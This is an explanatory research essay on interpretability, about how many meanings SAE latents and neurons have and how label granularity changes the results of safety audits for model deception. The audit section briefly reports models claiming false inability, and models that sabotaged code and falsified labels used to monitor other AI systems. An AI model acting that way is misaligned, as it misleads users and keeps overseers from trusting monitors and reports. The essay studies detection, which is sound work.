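In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a program that writes a three-part account of a latent: what makes it fire, which words the model becomes more likely to produce when researchers amplify it, and how the two are connected. One latent, for example, fires on mentions of tourism and promotes destination names such as Malibu and Kauai. Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated the accounts of 40 latents from 1 to 5, without seeing the program's scores or each other's ratings.

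They agreed for 37 of the 40 on whether the proposed connection deserved at least a 4 for plausibility, which gives a kappa of 0.826 after correcting for chance. The team had deliberately picked latents with low, middling and high scores, which probably made plausible accounts easier to tell from implausible ones than in a random sample.

The two researchers agreed less when they had to decide whether two meanings were the same. They classed each latent's input and output as expressing the same concept, expressing different but connected concepts, or having no clear connection. They agreed on 28 of the 40 latents, for a kappa of 0.576, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.29. If both had used the three categories at the same rates, chance agreement would have been at least 0.33, so their rates must have differed noticeably. One may have been more willing to call two meanings the same,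 although the published figures don't show which categories they disagreed about.

Jin and colleagues ran a user study as part of their work on C2R, the training penalty that discourages splitting. For each latent, three annotators read texts on which it fired, wrote a one-sentence description, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it. Each annotator made 450 predictions, so the study covered 30 latents, from SAEs with five levels of sparsity. On average, the annotators' predictions matched those of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time.

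The study does not report how well the annotators agreed with one another, or how often they predicted that a latent would fire. The 97.3% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.94 if an annotator and the model each predicted firing for a third of the texts, or 0.78 if they each did so for one text in 15. Agreement was high in either case, but it only concerned where a latent fires. Two people could make identical predictions even if one labeled the latent "deception" and the other labeled it "liars in fiction and scam warnings".

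Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, came closer to asking how varied a feature's meaning is. Crowdworkers recruited from an online group of machine learning researchers described features and rated how interpretable and how "semantically complex" each one was, from 0 to 100. Random latents averaged 52.8 for interpretability and random neurons 32.6. The paper doesn't report the complexity ratings or any figures for agreement between annotators. It notes that annotators often described a feature by topic, such as text about politics, and overlooked grammar, such as plural nouns. Two people who notice different things about the same firings may well divide those firings differently.

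The nearest thing to a count of meanings is the PRISM check in the previous section, which compared one co-author with a language model on six features. A proper study could ask several people to sort the same excerpts by meaning. Suppose a "deception" latent has four excerpts, two about liars in fiction and two about scams. One annotator puts all four in one group, and another separates the liars from the scams. Of the six possible pairs of excerpts, the first annotator treats all six as having the same meaning and the second treats only two as the same, so they agree on two. Chance alone predicts that much agreement, given how often each annotator answers "same", so kappa is 0 even though both would accept "deception" as a plausible label.

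### One label for 101 latents

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined the opposite relation, in which many features have one label. The paper calls this descriptive collision. McCann reanalysed labels that Marks and colleagues had written for 722 latents from two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. (The paper lists 470 latents from one model and 277 from the other, which makes 747. It mentions removing one duplicate but doesn't explain the rest of the difference.)

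The 722 latents have only 235 different labels. Of these latents, 101 are labeled "Plural nouns", and 593 (82.1%) share a label with at least one other.

Each label applies to 3.07 latents on average, but the average latent is in a group of about 22 that share a label, as calculated from the sizes of the fifteen largest groups. The two averages differ because more than half of the labels apply to only one latent, which lowers the average per label, while a latent picked at random is more likely to come from a large group.

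McCann also measures how far a label narrows down the choice of latent. Picking out one of $N$ equally likely latents takes $\log_2 N$ bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed if each answer halves the candidates. If $n_a$ latents have the label $a$, someone who reads that label still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits. Averaged over all the latents, the labels therefore supply

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

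bits. Take eight latents, of which four have the label "plural nouns", two have "she", one has "cities" and one has "dates". Without labels, picking one out takes 3 bits. With them, it still takes (4/8 × 2) + (2/8 × 1) = 1.25 bits on average, so the labels supply 1.75.

Identifying one of the 722 latents, if all are equally likely, takes 9.50 bits, and the labels supply 6.65 of them. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely latents. The "plural nouns" group alone accounts for 0.93 of the missing bits.

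The calculation counts labels as different whenever their wording differs, so "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three labels. Merging them would lower the figure from 6.65 bits to 6.56. A high figure doesn't prove that the labels are good, because numbering the latents from 1 to 722 would give the full 9.50 bits without describing any of them.

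### Why these labels repeat so often

Marks and colleagues chose their latents in a way that made repetition likely. They were studying circuits, sets of components that together produce a particular behaviour. Eight of the 11 annotated circuits in their paper make a verb agree with its subject, as in choosing "has" or "have" after "the girls that the teacher sees". To find these circuits, they compared sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and kept the latents that most affected the choice of verb.

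Latents selected this way will mostly relate to grammatical number. Thirteen of the fifteen most common labels do, and they cover 307 latents, or 43% of the total. The other two, "she" and "he", probably come from the circuit of a classifier that had learned to guess people's professions from their gender.

The researchers also had no need for distinctive labels, because the labels only had to show what part each latent played. An earlier version of the paper, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), explains that they annotated every latent in the agreement circuits and did not combine similar ones. Marks and colleagues warn that labels may vary with the annotator and the task.

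The 82.1% figure is therefore not an estimate for SAEs in general. A random sample would avoid the concentration on grammatical number, but it could make repetition look rarer than it is. Suppose every label in an SAE with 16,384 latents applied to exactly two latents. In a random sample of 722, only about 4% would appear to share a label, because the other latent with the same label would usually be outside the sample. Measuring repetition properly requires labelling every latent in an SAE.

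McCann expects automated labels to repeat at least as often but did not test this. Counting identical labels would be a poor test, because automated labels are often much longer than the human ones, which averaged three words. Zhang and Wang's labels, described in the previous section, averaged about 23 words, and two labels of that length can mean the same thing without matching word for word.

Repeated labels are also sometimes correct, because a model may represent the same thing in many places, each with its own SAE. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found latents at several depths, starting from the model's input, that detect whether a noun is singular or plural. Of the 106 labels that McCann found more than once, 60 occur in more than one layer, and McCann acknowledges that this kind of repetition can be informative about the model.

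Layers don't explain all the repeated labels. The 101 "plural nouns" latents are spread over 18 places, an average of between five and six in each, and all ten "she" latents are in the same place. Some of these latents may be the result of feature splitting. Others differ in ways that the annotators noticed but left out of the label. They added separate notes to 70 of the 722 latents, and the notes on "plural nouns" include "algebra contexts", "scientific contexts" and "multiple languages". McCann's count uses only the labels, so it understates the distinctions the annotators noticed.

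Several latents can also fit the same label because none of them covers the concept alone. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched latents from SAEs for image models to concepts that people had annotated. The matches were better when they allowed several latents per concept instead of one.

### Scoring whether a label tells latents apart

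McCann argues that the usual scores can't reveal shared labels, because two latents with the same label that fire on the same test texts must get the same detection score. That is true, but no description of what makes such latents fire could distinguish them.

Detection can sometimes expose a label shared by latents that fire on different texts. A latent that fires only on plural nouns in algebra would score badly with the label "plural nouns". But detection could miss a shared "deception" label, because few of the test texts would involve deception.

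McCann proposes a discrimination score, which compares a latent with similar latents instead of with random text. It takes four steps:

1. Choose several neighbours, which are latents that fire on many of the same texts.
2. For each neighbour, collect pairs of texts. The latent fires on the first text but the neighbour doesn't, and the neighbour fires on the second but the latent doesn't.
3. Give a judge the latent's label, and ask how likely the latent is to fire on each text.
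4. Find the share of pairs in which the judge gives the first text the higher probability, and average over the neighbours.

Suppose a latent fires on liars in fiction. One of its two neighbours fires on scam warnings and the other on the model's own false statements, and there are four pairs of texts for each.

| Neighbour | Pairs judged correctly with "deception" | Pairs judged correctly with "liars in fiction" |
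|---|---|---|
| Scam warnings | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The model's own false statements | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Discrimination score | 0.50 | 0.875 |

The label "deception" fits both texts in every pair, so the judge can only guess. In an ordinary detection test, where the other texts are random, both labels could score close to 100%.

McCann hasn't tried the score on any real latents. One problem with the definition is that it counts ties as failures. If a judge gave both texts a probability of 0.9 every time, the score would be 0, although McCann expects a label that fits both latents to score about 0.5. Counting each tie as half a success would fix this.

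The choice of neighbours is a more serious problem. McCann ranks them by the number of texts on which both latents fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. When a feature splits cleanly, the resulting latents hardly ever fire on the same text, so they would rank low. The method might never compare the latents in the table, even if all three were labelled "deception". McCann mentions the alternative of choosing latents with similar directions, which seems more likely to include these three.

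McCann's less demanding proposal is to divide a label's detection score by the number of latents that have the label. If a "plural nouns" latent scored 0.95 and 100 other latents had the same label, its score would drop to less than 0.01, even if the label was accurate and the other latents were all in different layers. Adding a serial number to each label would restore the score to 0.95, so the adjustment is a poor guide to quality.

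A low discrimination score could also come from the latents rather than from a poor label. EleutherAI's *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that label scores make it hard to separate the quality of an explanation from the interpretability of the latent. If two latents differ in a way that nobody can describe, even the best label won't distinguish them.

### How labels depend on the text

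In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in the language model BERT could seem to have different meanings depending on which collection of text they searched for the excerpts that activated it most strongly. A label based on one collection could therefore be misleading even if everyone who read the excerpts agreed on it.

Liu and colleagues found a related problem with SAE latents. In Neuronpedia's 45 example texts for one latent in Gemma-2-2B, the latent fired mostly on "the". When the researchers fed the model nearly every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, the latent fired on 22 tokens, none of which appeared in the examples. They included "InThe" and the Italian words "nel" and "nella", which mean "in the". Someone who saw only the examples might have labelled the latent "the", but the single tokens suggest something closer to "in the", in several languages.

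The new label had gaps too. Its most specific version mentioned only Italian words like "nel" and "nella". That version scored perfectly on two tests, which checked that the latent fired on texts written to fit the label and didn't fire on similar texts that didn't fit. But neither test checks for triggers that a label misses, and in the single-token test the latent had fired most strongly on "InThe", which the label doesn't cover.

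Testing a latent on single tokens can also mislead. Another latent fired on none of the 255,994 tokens when each appeared alone, but it fired on 39 of them, including "flawless" and "soundness", when they followed the word "Despite".

Liu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, and the missing tokens may occur in Neuronpedia's text but not in the examples. Across 100 latents, labels that started from Neuronpedia's examples scored slightly higher than labels that started from single tokens (91.4% vs. 88.5%), so ordinary text is not a worse source in general. But neither source is likely to include a model's own false statements, so an auditor has to collect some to test whether a "deception" latent fires on them.

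## Should meanings be counted by what triggers a feature or by what it does?

Most feature labels describe what makes the feature fire. A feature also changes what the model computes next, and counting those effects can give a different number of meanings. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds "John" when the answer is either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated triggers but one output. An existing automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John.

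Barez and colleagues' definition of a polysemantic neuron, given in the first section, combines both standards. The neuron must respond to two distinct concepts and affect the behaviour associated with each. Under this definition, the "John" neuron would be polysemantic if switching it off made the model worse at both questions, even though it made the same contribution each time.

### What a neuron reads and what it writes

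Each neuron has one set of weights for reading and another for writing. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gives the output of an MLP layer, without its constant terms, as

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector that enters the layer and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU. The input vector $\mathbf{k}_i$ determines what triggers neuron $i$, and the output vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream. To count meanings by triggers, one looks at the texts that match $\mathbf{k}_i$, and to count them by effects, one looks at $\mathbf{v}_i$ and what later layers do with it.

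Llama and Qwen models use a variant called SwiGLU, which gives each neuron two input vectors and multiplies the results:

$$h_i = \text{SiLU}(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{g}_i)\,(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u}_i)$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative. If it is −2, a gate input of 3 gives an activation of about −5.7, while a gate input of −3 gives only about 0.3. A neuron can therefore fire strongly in the negative direction, which adds the reverse of its output vector. The "John" neuron adds "John" this way. The positive and negative directions are the neuron's poles, and they can have different meanings.

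At a given pole, a neuron always adds the same vector, scaled up or down. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector", meaning a vector that the model adds only in some contexts. If each vector counted as one meaning, every pole would have exactly one meaning, however mixed its triggers. That count would be uninformative, just as perfect agreement between annotators is uninformative when a word has only one sense. A useful count has to consider which concepts the vector contains, or how later layers use it.

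### Labels from weights and outputs

Researchers can work out what a feature reads and writes from the weights alone. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) does this for features made of several neurons. It adds up the neurons' input vectors, weighted by each neuron's part in the feature, to get the direction the feature reads, and adds up their output vectors in the same way to get the direction it writes. A label based on these directions would avoid the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT, where the label depended on which collection of text somebody had searched.

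A direction is harder to put into words. A model's last step compares the final activations with one direction for each token in its vocabulary, so one way to describe an output vector is to check which of these directions it matches best. This may not work well for early layers. In nine small GPT-2-type models, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) found that most of the network kept its content in directions roughly perpendicular to the vocabulary's, and only the last few layers turned that content into a prediction. An early neuron could therefore strongly affect the answer even if its output vector matched no particular token's direction.

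Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool to identify the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A Jacobian records how much a slight change in each number in an earlier layer would change each number in a later layer. The lens averages Jacobians over many token positions and uses the result to translate activations into words.

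Averaging can hide effects that depend on context. If an output vector makes "John" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half, the average may show no effect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster of similar activations. But it then combines these Jacobians into a single translation for each layer, so an output vector still gets only one reading per layer.

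Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That figure depends on which concepts the judge counts as unrelated. If an output vector favoured "John", "Matthew" and "Luke", one judge might see three different people, while another might see a single group of Gospel writers or common first names.

The 1% figure also counts only neurons that add unrelated concepts "at once". This excludes a neuron that adds one concept at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole. It also excludes the "John" neuron, which adds the same name on both kinds of occasion. So many neurons could have several unrelated triggers even if the 1% figure is right. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers, which suggests that the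 readings aren't specific to one layer.

The *Neuron Persona Library* labels neurons by a cruder method. For each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, it adds the neuron's output vector to the model's activations and asks the model "Who are you?", then repeats the test with the vector reversed. Adding one neuron's vector made the model answer that it was a smallpox virus. About 4% of the replies named someone or something other than an AI.

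These pushes were very strong, starting at 1.25 times the typical length of the activations. When the makers retested 580 clear personas, 536 reappeared. A language model wrote the labels, and nobody has checked them. The makers also warn that a neuron may act differently on other prompts, so the library's labels depend on the prompt much as trigger-based labels depend on the text.

### Circuits and modes

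In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire grouped a neuron's firings by their role in the model's computation. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

The researchers traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation and which later neurons used its output. They used these connections, which form a subcircuit, to work out what the neuron was computing on different occasions. They then clustered the subcircuits into modes. Two very different texts can belong to the same mode if the neuron performs the same computation in both. PRISM instead clusters the texts that trigger a neuron.

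Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for the vast majority of their causal effect. The rest had a few modes. Even when one mode dominates, the others may matter. One of the study's examples is a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. That mode would hardly affect an average over all the neuron's firings, but a label that omitted it would be wrong whenever it was active.

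A low count could also come from the clustering method, because a method that merges groups too readily will find few modes in any data. Tigges and colleagues used random directions as a baseline. A random direction mixes many neurons, so if neurons are natural units, their roles should be easier to group than those of random directions. This comparison can test whether neurons are better units than arbitrary mixtures, but not whether the modes have the right breadth. Palmer and colleagues' random groups of verb senses had the same limitation.

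The "John" neuron may have more than one mode, because a subcircuit includes both the neurons that drive it and the neurons that use its output. For example, five earlier neurons might drive it for the password cracker and five different ones for the Gospel, while the same five later neurons use its output both times. One simple way to measure how similar the two subcircuits are is to divide the number of neurons they share by the number that appear in either.

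| Neurons compared | Shared | In either subcircuit | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier only | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Later only | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Both | 5 | 15 | 0.33 |

A researcher who merges subcircuits with a similarity above 0.5 will count two modes for the neuron when comparing whole subcircuits, but one when comparing only the later neurons.

Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron seems monosemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept. They add that responses that look unrelated may turn out to have something in common once researchers understand the computation. They support this point with a 1985 paper by the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin, who argued that similarity alone can't explain why some things form a coherent concept. Any two things are alike in countless ways. Plums and lawnmowers, for instance, both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms.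 Murphy and Medin thought that people's theories about the world determine which similarities matter.

If a feature fires on both "Colorado" and "tornado", the two might be connected by weather, by the ending "ado", or not at all. We can't tell which from a list of triggers. Tracing the circuit may show which connection the model uses, if any, and this is an advantage of looking at function.

The team also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. A judge given a description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron fired in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is usually easy to reject. In a more demanding test, the researchers removed a neuron's activations and put back ones predicted from its description. For strong firings, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The test measures whether a description captures the activity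 the model depends on, but like the label scores in earlier sections, it doesn't show how many meanings the neuron has.

Tigges and colleagues define strong firings as the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's activations, and say that neurons have most of their influence in these ranges. Including weaker firings would probably make the neurons look more varied, as it did for the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent in the first section.

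### Are neurons "already clean"?

Cammarata, one of Tigges's co-authors, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. He argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons and that researchers can study networks directly, without first training an SAE. He estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Researchers don't yet understand the other 2% to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

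Cammarata says that the exact percentages depend on how strong a firing has to be to count, and on what counts as "one thing", such as whether to group closely related idioms in two languages. One neuron fires most strongly on the Titanic and more weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. It also seemed to fire in some unrelated contexts, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat". The tool used to assess the context was given only the earlier text, so it missed the connection.

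*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion about a unit's responses that don't fit its named concept. These responses recur, so they aren't noise. The paper argues that they are one thing rather than several concepts, and that this one thing looks mixed because researchers interpret it in the wrong terms. It tries describing the responses by the components that feed the unit instead.

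Cammarata cares more about why things share a neuron than how many there are. He attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that responds to one trigger learns during training to respond to a related one also. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Each step is reasonable, but the last trigger doesn't contain "iy". Cruse's series for the verb "like", from blondes to marshmallows, is a similar chain. The neuron's history explains why its triggers share a neuron but doesn't determine whether they are one meaning or three.

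Cammarata also retrained Inception v1, the image model with the cat-and-car neuron, using later improvements in network design. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the improved model. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had neurons for specific cars. This resembles feature splitting, but without an SAE. If this holds generally, a model's own neurons don't have a fixed level of detail either, because their breadth depends on how many neurons the designers provided.

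Some earlier evidence counts against Cammarata's thesis. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in the image model AlexNet. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and people found them easier to interpret. But AlexNet is even older than Inception v1, and Cammarata argues that early designs made neurons messy. The same comparison on a current language model would better test his thesis.

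Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with part of the thesis. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which needs compression more, but not in MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) explains that an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons special in a way that individual coordinates of the residual stream are not.

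Even without superposition, an MLP neuron could have several meanings, as the single neuron does in Bricken and colleagues' toy example. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen.

The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), counts the neurons a model needs, not their meanings. Tigges and colleagues had silenced the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai took the same 2.9% as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

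A full account of a single prediction may therefore be longer for a larger model. That doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because the number of neurons needed for a prediction doesn't determine how many meanings each neuron has. All 286,000 neurons could have one meaning each, and if a model needed only a hundred neurons per token, each of those could still have ten. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

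inneratom-ai also found that neurons in experts looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when k-means, rather than the router, sorted the tokens. Much of their apparent simplicity therefore came from the sorting. Similarly, "handbag" might seem to have only one sense to somebody who read only dance music reviews. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

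testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts the Goodfire results were based on, and proposed tests on gibberish, on new patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to make it misbehave. This is a reasonable request, since a neuron could have one mode on ordinary text and another that appears only on unusual text.

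### Do effects settle the level of detail?

Evidence about effects can settle some disputes. If a "deception" latent affected later computation in the same way for fictional liars and scam warnings, the model would not be using that latent to tell them apart, even if readers found the distinction obvious. Effects can also reveal a link between triggers that look unrelated, as "boat" did for the Titanic neuron.

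But effects need grouping too, and people can describe them more or less broadly. We can say the "John" neuron has one effect, making the token "John" more likely, or two, helping the model recall the name of a program and the name of an evangelist. French would be a useful test, because the evangelist is "Jean" in French but the program is still "John the Ripper". If the neuron fired only for the program, it would seem to follow the spelling of the answer. If it fired for both and later layers produced "Jean" for the evangelist, it would seem to represent the name in any language.

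The choice of texts also matters. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) points out that reading a concept from neurons requires a set of inputs and a rule for turning the activations into a statement about each neuron. Its method, for models that read code, compares a construct in its proper role with the same token in another role, and measures each neuron's normal behavior on ordinary code. Studying effects requires similar choices about where to measure them and how to group the results.

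A single output vector may not have a single effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he applied it. He also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards one task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third. A neuron also adds one vector at varying strengths and in combination with others, so its effects could vary in the same way. But Hewitt trained his vectors to behave this way, so his results don't show that neurons' output vectors do.

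*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) describes an attempt to find units from a model's computation by looking for directions that matter to later computation and interact with few others. The method found interpretable features in two toy models, one trained on modular arithmetic and the other on small images. In two small language models, however, many of the features still interacted, and they were no easier to interpret than principal components.

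As with PRISM's descriptions, the threshold for grouping matters little if a neuron's effects fall into two widely separated groups, but it matters a great deal if they form a chain, like the triggers from "iy" to "do it yourself". Researchers could show which case applies by reporting the number of modes at several thresholds, with separate counts for the neurons that drive the neuron and those that use its output.

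## How does the level of detail change what a safety audit concludes?

An auditor could use the same activity in a "deception" latent to report deception in 10% of a model's transcripts or in 1%, depending on how finely they divide the latent's meaning. An audit is a structured search for unsafe behaviour or hidden aims in a model. Auditors can use features to count how often something happens, compare two versions of a model, or find transcripts worth reading, and the level of detail affects each use differently.

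### An audit of 1,000 transcripts

Suppose an auditor runs the "deception" latent from the first section over 1,000 transcripts of a model talking with users, and it fires in 100. Of these, 60 contain fiction about liars, 30 contain warnings about scams, and 10 contain a false statement by the model. The auditor also checks every transcript by hand, which would be too slow in a large audit, and finds false statements by the model in 40, including 30 where the latent did not fire.

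An auditor who lumps a latent's meanings together reports deception in 10% of transcripts, while one who splits them reports the relevant kind in 1%. The true rate of false statements is 4%. The 10% figure is too high because 90 of the firings were about something else, and the 1% figure is too low because sorting the latent's firings can't find false statements on which it didn't fire.

Of the 100 transcripts the latent flags, 10 contain what the auditor is looking for, so its precision is 10%. It flags 10 of the 40 real cases, so its recall is 25%. Rewriting the label changes neither figure, and someone still has to read all 100 transcripts to find the 10 real cases.

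A second latent could change both figures. Suppose the SAE also has a narrower latent that fires on 25 of the 30 missed cases and on nothing else. Feature absorption can cause this, because a narrow latent takes over cases that a broad one should cover.

| Latent used | Transcripts flagged | False statements found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad latent | 100 | 10 | 10% | 25% |
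| Narrow latent | 25 | 25 | 100% | 62.5% |
| Either one | 125 | 35 | 28% | 87.5% |

The auditor has to know about the narrow latent to use it. If its label is "confident claims about dates", a search for labels containing "deception" won't find it.

Precision also depends on the transcripts. Suppose the auditor runs the broad latent on 1,000 transcripts from a coding assistant, where people seldom ask for stories. The model again makes 40 false statements and the latent again fires on 10 of them, but it fires on only 5 other transcripts. Precision is now 67%, although the latent and its label are the same.

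A label can pass a reasonable test and still have low precision for the auditor's purpose. Templeton and colleagues checked several latents for specificity, meaning that the labelled concept is reliably present when the latent fires. They asked Claude 3 Opus to rate firings from 0 (irrelevant text) to 3 (text that the latent cleanly identifies). If the label is "deception", a firing on a story about a liar or on a scam warning deserves a 3. The latent in the example could therefore score 3 on at least 90 of its 100 firings, none of which involves the model deceiving anyone.

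### Long transcripts and weak firings

The example counts a transcript as flagged if the latent fires anywhere in it, so longer transcripts are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a latent fires by accident on one token in 10,000, independently each time, it will flag about 5% of 500-token chats but 86% of 20,000-token agent sessions. An audit could then report far more "deception" among agents only because their transcripts are longer.

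Averaging the latent's strength over the whole transcript creates the opposite problem, because the same amount of lying scores lower in a longer transcript. Twenty tokens of lying, each with a strength of 1, average 0.04 over a 500-token chat and 0.001 over a 20,000-token session.

Counting only strong firings can make an audit miss more false statements, even though strong firings usually fit a label better. If the latent responds most strongly to fiction, a higher threshold could keep 50 of the 60 stories, 8 of the 30 scam warnings and only 2 of the 10 false statements. Precision would fall from 10% to about 3%, and recall from 25% to 5%. Searching for text that makes a neuron fire as strongly as possible has a similar weakness. Tigges and colleagues used descriptions of neurons to write text that made them fire more strongly than anything in a ten-billion-token collection. For a "deception"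 neuron, such text might be a melodramatic story about a traitor, which wouldn't show whether the neuron also fires weakly when the model lies.

### Comparing two versions of a model

If the auditor tests a new version of the model on another 1,000 transcripts, a count that combines several meanings can hide a change, because a rise in the count for one meaning can cancel a fall in the count for another.

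| What the latent fires on | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction about liars | 60 | 45 |
| Scam warnings | 30 | 30 |
| The model's own false statements | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The total hasn't changed, but the latent now activates on two and a half times as many false statements. An audit could also make the opposite error, because the total will rise if users ask for more spy stories, even though the model is no less honest.

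Even with the split count, a rise from 10 to 25 could mean that the new version makes more false statements, or that it still makes 40 and the latent now activates on more of them. To find out which, the auditor has to check some transcripts where the latent doesn't activate.

Splitting also creates more chances for a false alarm. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If an auditor tests 20 independent features this way and none has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each feature is tested at the 0.25% level.

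That stricter standard can hide real changes. A rise from 10 to 25 cases in 1,000 has a p-value of about 0.01, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 1% of the time. The rise is significant at the 5% level but not at 0.25%. If the auditor had made only two categories, the model's own false statements and everything else, the corrected level would have been 2.5%, and the rise would have been significant.

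Splitting the false statements themselves makes the change even harder to detect. If five narrower latents share them equally, each latent's count rises from 2 to 5, and none of those increases is significant even without a correction for multiple comparisons. An auditor who divides the feature too finely can therefore miss the same change as one who doesn't divide it at all.

### What counts as deception?

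The worked example counts false statements, and few people would call all of them deception. An auditor can't calculate precision or recall until somebody decides which transcripts contain deception.

DeLeeuw and colleagues compare three earlier definitions of deception. Park and colleagues define it as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Ward and colleagues require the speaker to intend to communicate something they don't believe. Verma and colleagues define it as departing from factual truth to serve a goal. DeLeeuw and colleagues look instead for output that misrepresents reality, appears strategically misleading and lacks transparency. They want a definition that is based on behaviour and assumes nothing about a model's beliefs. But their first criterion includes "knowingly false information", which is hard to identify without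 deciding what the model knows.

To see how much the definition matters, suppose the 40 false statements consist of 22 honest mistakes, 12 lies meant to mislead the user, and 6 lies told in a game the user asked to play. The latent fires on 1 of the mistakes, 8 of the lies meant to mislead, and 1 of the lies told in a game. In another 20 transcripts, the model misleads the user without saying anything false, and the latent doesn't fire.

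| What counts as deception | Cases | Cases flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any false statement | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Any lie, including in games | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| Lies meant to mislead the user | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| Anything meant to mislead the user, even if true | 32 | 8 | 25% |

The same latent detects either a quarter or two-thirds of the cases, depending on the definition. The first and last definitions give the same recall, although they mostly cover different transcripts.

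It is also hard to separate lies from mistakes by reading a transcript. The model's internal features could show which false statements the model represents as false, but an auditor testing whether they do can't also use them to sort the test cases, because that would check the features against themselves.

Work listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* includes several borderline cases. When given a harmful version of a task they could otherwise do, Claude models sometimes claimed to lack the ability instead of refusing. One auditor might count this as the refusal the developer wanted, and another as a false statement to a user. In case studies from the summer of 2026, models from several developers sabotaged code and falsified labels used to monitor other AI systems. A false label misleads a monitor rather than a user, and sabotaged code can mislead people without any statement. A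 latent tested only on false statements to users might miss both.

Auditors don't need a perfect definition of deception to reject a bad detector. A latent that doesn't activate when a model knowingly lies to a user for its own advantage is a poor deception detector by any of these definitions. Auditors therefore have good reason to begin with obvious cases, as Quine's test for word senses does with "port". But an auditor who wants to report how often a model deceives people also has to decide whether less obvious cases count as deception.

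### Lying in a game

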